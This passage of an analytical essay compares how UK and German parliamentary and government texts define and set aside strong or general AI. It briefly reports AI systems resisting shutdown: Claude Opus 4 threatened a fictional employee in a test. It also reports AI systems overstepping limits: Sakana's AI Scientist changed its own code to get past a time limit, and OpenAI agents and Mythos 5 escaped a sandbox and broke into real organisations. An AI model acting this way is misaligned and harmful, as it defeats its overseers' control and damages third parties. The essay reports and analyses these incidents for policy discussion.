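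Lord Leong, who spoke for the government on 8 January, said that some experts expected general AI by 2030 but that nobody could be sure. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and a project worth up to £15 million would fund research on keeping AI under control. But he wanted to regulate most AI "at the point of use". Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this would leave the developers of general AI unregulated. Leong replied that AI has many levels, from infrastructure and data to models, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything.

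This is the 2018 recommendation with a research programme added. Ministers no longer dismiss the possibility of losing control of AI, and they fund research on it, but companies submit their models for testing voluntarily. At the end of the debate on the moratorium, a minister rejected the proposal and argued that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

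On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. Leong repeated that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that it "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", although he had not said that. A few minutes later, Lord Ranger told the House that most experts predicted general AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Hansard records both claims about expert opinion, and neither Leong nor Ranger named a survey.

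### The human rights inquiry

The word "mundane" came up again when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, was examining how to regulate AI. One witness said that he had once thought of AI purely as a way to help humanity but now saw that it could also do tremendous harm. He told the committee that it had a hard job separating "the mundane issues that we deal with today", such as privacy, biased algorithms and unemployment, from the existential risks of future AI. He made the same division as the Lords had in 2018, but he didn't think the existential risks could be left for later.

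Another committee also still heard from a sceptic in 2026, who accused AI companies of exaggerating danger to sell products. When Anthropic said its new model Mythos was too dangerous to release, he recalled that OpenAI had said the same about GPT-2 in 2019. "They cry wolf all the time", he said, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The comparison is fair, since GPT-2 did little harm when OpenAI finally released it. But it was less persuasive by the end of July, when Anthropic disclosed that a later model, Mythos 5, was one of three that had broken into real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

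On 14 September 2026 the human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in an announcement headed *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. This was a committee finding, unlike the speeches in the Lords, and it contradicts the 2018 advice to rely on existing regulators. But the committee's stated reason was human rights, so the finding was not a judgment on superintelligence. A week earlier, the government had published an AI policy update that listed no bill on the most advanced models.

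## How German parliamentary texts set strong AI aside

Like the Lords, the German government in 2018 settled by definition which AI its policy would cover. Its ministries for research, the economy and labour wrote a national AI strategy that year, and the government sent it to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 15 November. In it, the government (Bundesregierung 2018) divided AI researchers "very abstractly" into two schools. The "strong" school holds that AI systems can have the same intellectual abilities as humans, or even surpass them. The "weak" school concentrates on solving practical problems with methods from mathematics and computer science.

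The government sided with the weak school and listed five fields of work:

- automated reasoning, such as proving that hardware and software are correct
- knowledge-based systems that imitate and support human experts
- pattern recognition, including machine learning
- robotics
- interaction between people and machines through speech, images and gestures

The two schools are compatible, because the first is defined by a belief about what is possible and the second by a choice of what to work on. An engineer could believe that machines will one day surpass people and still spend a career on software that finds tumours. Likewise, the government could choose to work on practical problems without denying that strong AI is possible, and its definition contains no such denial. Anyone who cites the definition as an official finding that superintelligence is fiction reads too much into it.

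The choice suited the ministries, which planned to spend about three billion euros by 2025, create at least 100 professorships and make "AI made in Germany" a recognised mark of quality. None of these plans required a view on superintelligence. But the ministries had also written in the foreword that embedding AI in society meant anticipating future developments, including their risks, as far as possible, and focusing on existing practical problems does little to help with that.

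The ministries attributed AI's recent progress to exponentially more powerful hardware and its use on large amounts of data. Bentley had told the European Parliament eight months earlier that more computing power was not enough. The German account matched the next two years better, as more data and computing power helped GPT-3 improve on GPT-2.

### Abilities or a mind

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI," for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI," for the view that a computer running the right program would have a mind of its own and literally understand things. Neither view concerned how much the machine could do. The German government's definition of strong AI is about capability, so it would include a superintelligence with no inner life and exclude a program that truly understood only as much as a toddler does.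 Searle's definition would classify both the opposite way.

German texts often mix the two senses of "strong AI". Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a paper from a government-funded network of experts, dates the distinction to the 1980s and describes strong AI as the goal of reproducing human intelligence in full, "including consciousness and intentionality". (Intentionality is the philosophical term for the way thoughts are about something.) Some German authors have used "strong AI" in another sense, for systems that develop themselves beyond their original purpose.

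This matters for policy because the arguments about danger concern a machine's abilities. Häggström's paperclip machine needs to plan and outwit its engineers, but it does not need to feel anything. An official who takes "strong AI" to mean a conscious machine may have good reasons to doubt that one will ever exist, and may then wrongly conclude that those doubts also rule out the danger.

German already had better terms. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) covered general intelligence and superintelligence in one chapter and artificial consciousness in another. Metzinger, a co-author, later spoke at the Brussels workshop. The group also argued that people should take even improbable risks very seriously if they are large enough, which is close to the argument Häggström made to the European Parliament.

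### Three sentences in 800 pages

The Bundestag had meanwhile set up a study commission on AI in June 2018, with 19 of its own members and 19 outside experts. The commission held 94 meetings, counting those of its six project groups, and its report of about 800 pages appeared on 28 October 2020. Two people who had served on it, a trade unionist and a Social Democrat, collected passages of interest to unions word for word. Their selection, Schröder and Röspel (2020), includes the reasons the commission gave on page 50 for leaving strong AI out:

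1. No AI system today comes even close to human abilities.
2. Scientists dispute how close AI systems can come to them at all.
3. A development of this kind counts as very unlikely in the short or medium term.

The commission "therefore" concentrated on weak AI systems that were already in use, or whose use seemed realistic within the next few years.

The first reason was true of the whole range of human abilities, but it is too sweeping for individual ones, since the commission itself noted that programs had long played chess better than people. The second reason leaves the question open, so the commission did not share Bentley's certainty.

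The argument depends mostly on the third reason, which is also the vaguest. In that sentence, the commission doesn't name anyone who holds this view, and "medium term" could mean five years or twenty. Still, it was a fair reading of expert opinion, since the researchers surveyed in 2019 had put the chance of machines doing almost all economically relevant work by 2060 at 50%. But the commission didn't indicate how likely it thought an early surprise was.

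According to the official English summary, German Bundestag (2020), commission members also repeatedly criticised the term "AI" as "awkward and emotionally charged" and likely to raise exaggerated hopes and fears. They deliberately didn't define it, but described AI systems as human-designed combinations of hardware and software that solve complex problems, and mostly studied those that learn. The exclusion of general AI comes from the sentence about weak systems, since nothing in this description rules it out.

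Members disagreed on many other issues, and the report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. In one dissent, Christian Democratic members and several experts objected to recommendations on data and law.

### Questions the commission could answer

With 38 members and two years to work, the commission had to leave something out, and limiting its scope allowed it to be precise elsewhere, as in its analysis of automated decisions by public authorities. The German constitution entitles people to have a court review what the state does to them. Where the law leaves an official some discretion, the court must know the considerations behind the decision. Neural networks did not reveal these considerations, so the commission concluded that authorities could not let such systems make these decisions. Full automation was possible only where a statute allowed it and fixed the outcome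 in advance.

No law covered cases where the AI only advised an official. The commission thought the need for such a law depended largely on how often officials simply follow the AI's recommendation, which researchers could measure. This reasoning does not depend on whether the AI is weak or strong, and it applies equally to an official who asks a language model for advice today.

The commission addressed control even though it focused on weak AI. Schröder, who had sat on the executive of the services union ver.di, graded the commission's work against the union's demands. He gave a green light to the demand that AI be transparent and "demonstrably controllable at all times". This was his own judgement, but it suggests that members could agree on control as a requirement for products and workplaces. They also recommended certification and approval procedures, with new requirements limited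 to high-risk uses, much as Bentley had asked.

In its passages on ethics, the commission warned that when people speak of "(weak!) AI" that learns, judges or acts, they should not expect what they would expect of human learning or judgement. Expert answers to a committee, published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2017), had already called both "learning" and "intelligence" anthropomorphisms. The warning is sensible, and Pinker would have endorsed it. But it has no bearing on how capable machines may become, because a system can do many things without doing any of them as a human would.

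### Where to put ChatGPT

OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3 five months before the commission's report. The commission's inquiry covered systems whose use seemed realistic within a few years, so GPT-3 belonged in it. The label "weak" fitted GPT-3 less well, because OpenAI had not built it for a particular practical problem.

Röser (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a working paper from a German university of applied sciences, noted that some systems did not clearly belong to either weak or strong AI and proposed a third category, "mittlere KI", or medium AI. Officials do not seem to have adopted the idea. The *Glossar mit Grundbegriffen zu künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) on Berufsbildung NRW, North Rhine-Westphalia's vocational education site, still has only two categories and puts ChatGPT and Gemini under weak AI, with Siri and Alexa.

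| Definition | What strong AI requires | Where a general-purpose model falls |
|---|---|---|
| Searle, 1980 | a mind that really understands | Philosophers disagree, and no accepted test exists |
| Bundesregierung, 2018 | human intellectual abilities, or greater ones | Short of "strong" for most researchers, but much broader than a tool for one practical problem |
| Berufsbildung NRW, 2025 | human-like learning, understanding and problem-solving in different contexts | Under "weak", although it solves problems in many contexts |

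According to the glossary, weak AI can act only within its defined area of application because it has no real understanding or consciousness. This reasoning is mistaken, since a pocket calculator and ChatGPT may be equally unconscious, yet ChatGPT can also draft a contract or explain a poem. The glossary is a teaching aid and shouldn't be held to the standard of a law. But it was written when millions of people were already using a chatbot for unrelated tasks, and its division of AI into weak and strong still led to the chatbot being described as a specialized system.

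The government's five fields have a similar problem, because a single model can now do work that was reasonably listed under separate fields in 2018. Gemini, for example, recognises images, holds spoken conversations and answers questions that once required an expert system, and researchers have trained it further to plan a car's path.

When AI is classified only as weak or strong, everything short of a human-level mind is weak. AI could become more capable every year for a decade and still count as weak, so a government that waited for strong AI before acting would get no signal along the way. The word "weak" also sounds harmless. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have counted as weak AI by the usual German definition.

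The focus on practical problems also directs attention to finished products. Humm, Lingner and Schmidt argue that technology assessors should study AI research as well as applications, and that public debate often neglects the research. The commission divided much of its work by area of use, with project groups on business, government, health, mobility, the media, and work, education and research. A company trying to build a general-purpose model does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Something dangerous may also happen during training or testing, before there is an application to assess.

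### From the two categories to "general-purpose"

The Bundestag also gets advice on such questions from its permanent Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). In 2016 TAB published a report by Christoph Kehl and Christopher Coenen on the blurring boundary between humans and machines. Its title refers to both "technologies" and "visions". These terms are more useful than "weak" and "strong" because a vision can influence research funding and public opinion whether or not it comes true. In April 2023 TAB published a background paper by Steffen Albrecht on ChatGPT and other language models, their possible applications and their effects.

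On 15 May 2024, the Bundestag's research committee held a public hearing on a Christian Democratic motion to strengthen AI as a "key technology for Germany's future" (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung*, 2024). The motion's title resembles the language of the 2018 strategy.

Loss of control came up much more directly in summer 2025, when members of the far-right AfD sent the government 30 questions about AI that acts on its own. They cited a test, earlier than the one with 16 models, in which Claude Opus 4 had threatened a fictional employee to avoid being shut down, reportedly in 84 per cent of runs. Their other example was "AI Scientist", a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that had changed its own code to get around a time limit. They took both cases at face value, as signs of a new level of autonomy.

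Bundesregierung (2025), the reply of 21 July, refers to "general-purpose AI" models and quotes the definition in the EU's AI Act, rather than sorting AI into weak and strong. A model falls into this previously missing category because of its breadth, and need not match humans or have a mind.

The government had no further information about the Claude test. It based its general view of such models partly on the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the scientific evidence for governments. The members had asked whether the government would prohibit models from changing their own code, or impose a moratorium on AI that might be able to do so. It replied that EU law regulates AI models, that the European Commission's AI Office supervises them and watches for unforeseen risks, and that Germany planned no national rules for them.

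This is a reasonable division of labour, since 27 separate laws on the same American and Chinese models would be hard to enforce. But it means that German legislators depend on an office in Brussels to notice problems. The government reported its own research funding of about 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024 for interdisciplinary projects on safe and responsible AI, plus 50 million a year for five university AI centres whose work includes such research.

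In one answer, the government missed the point of the question. The members had asked about compulsory "sandboxing" of experimental AI to stop autonomous functions from spreading. In computer security, a sandbox is a sealed-off environment that a program should be unable to leave. The government answered that the AI Act regulates *Reallabore*, which are supervised trials where companies can test new products. The study commission had also used "sandboxes" in that sense, as a way to speed up innovation. A year after the government's reply, OpenAI's agents got out of a computer-security sandbox.

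Parliamentary work on present harms has also continued. In *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, a motion from the left-wing party Die Linke, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) asked the Bundestag to take the social risks of AI applications seriously. According to the committee report of the same title (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), they called AI no cure-all and wanted the federal administration to be especially critical when using it. The study commission had also chosen to examine the risks of AI in use.

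A strong call to prepare for general AI has come from outside parliament. *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen*, published in July 2026 by the digital industry's trade association, Bitkom, described general AI as plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and Germany as insufficiently prepared. Bitkom's members would gain if the state spent more on AI, so its dates should be treated with some caution. One of its executives, Susanne Dehmel, had sat on the study commission as an expert. Bitkom's position does not quite contradict the commission's, because 2030 is ten years after the commission's report and nobody had said how long the medium term was.
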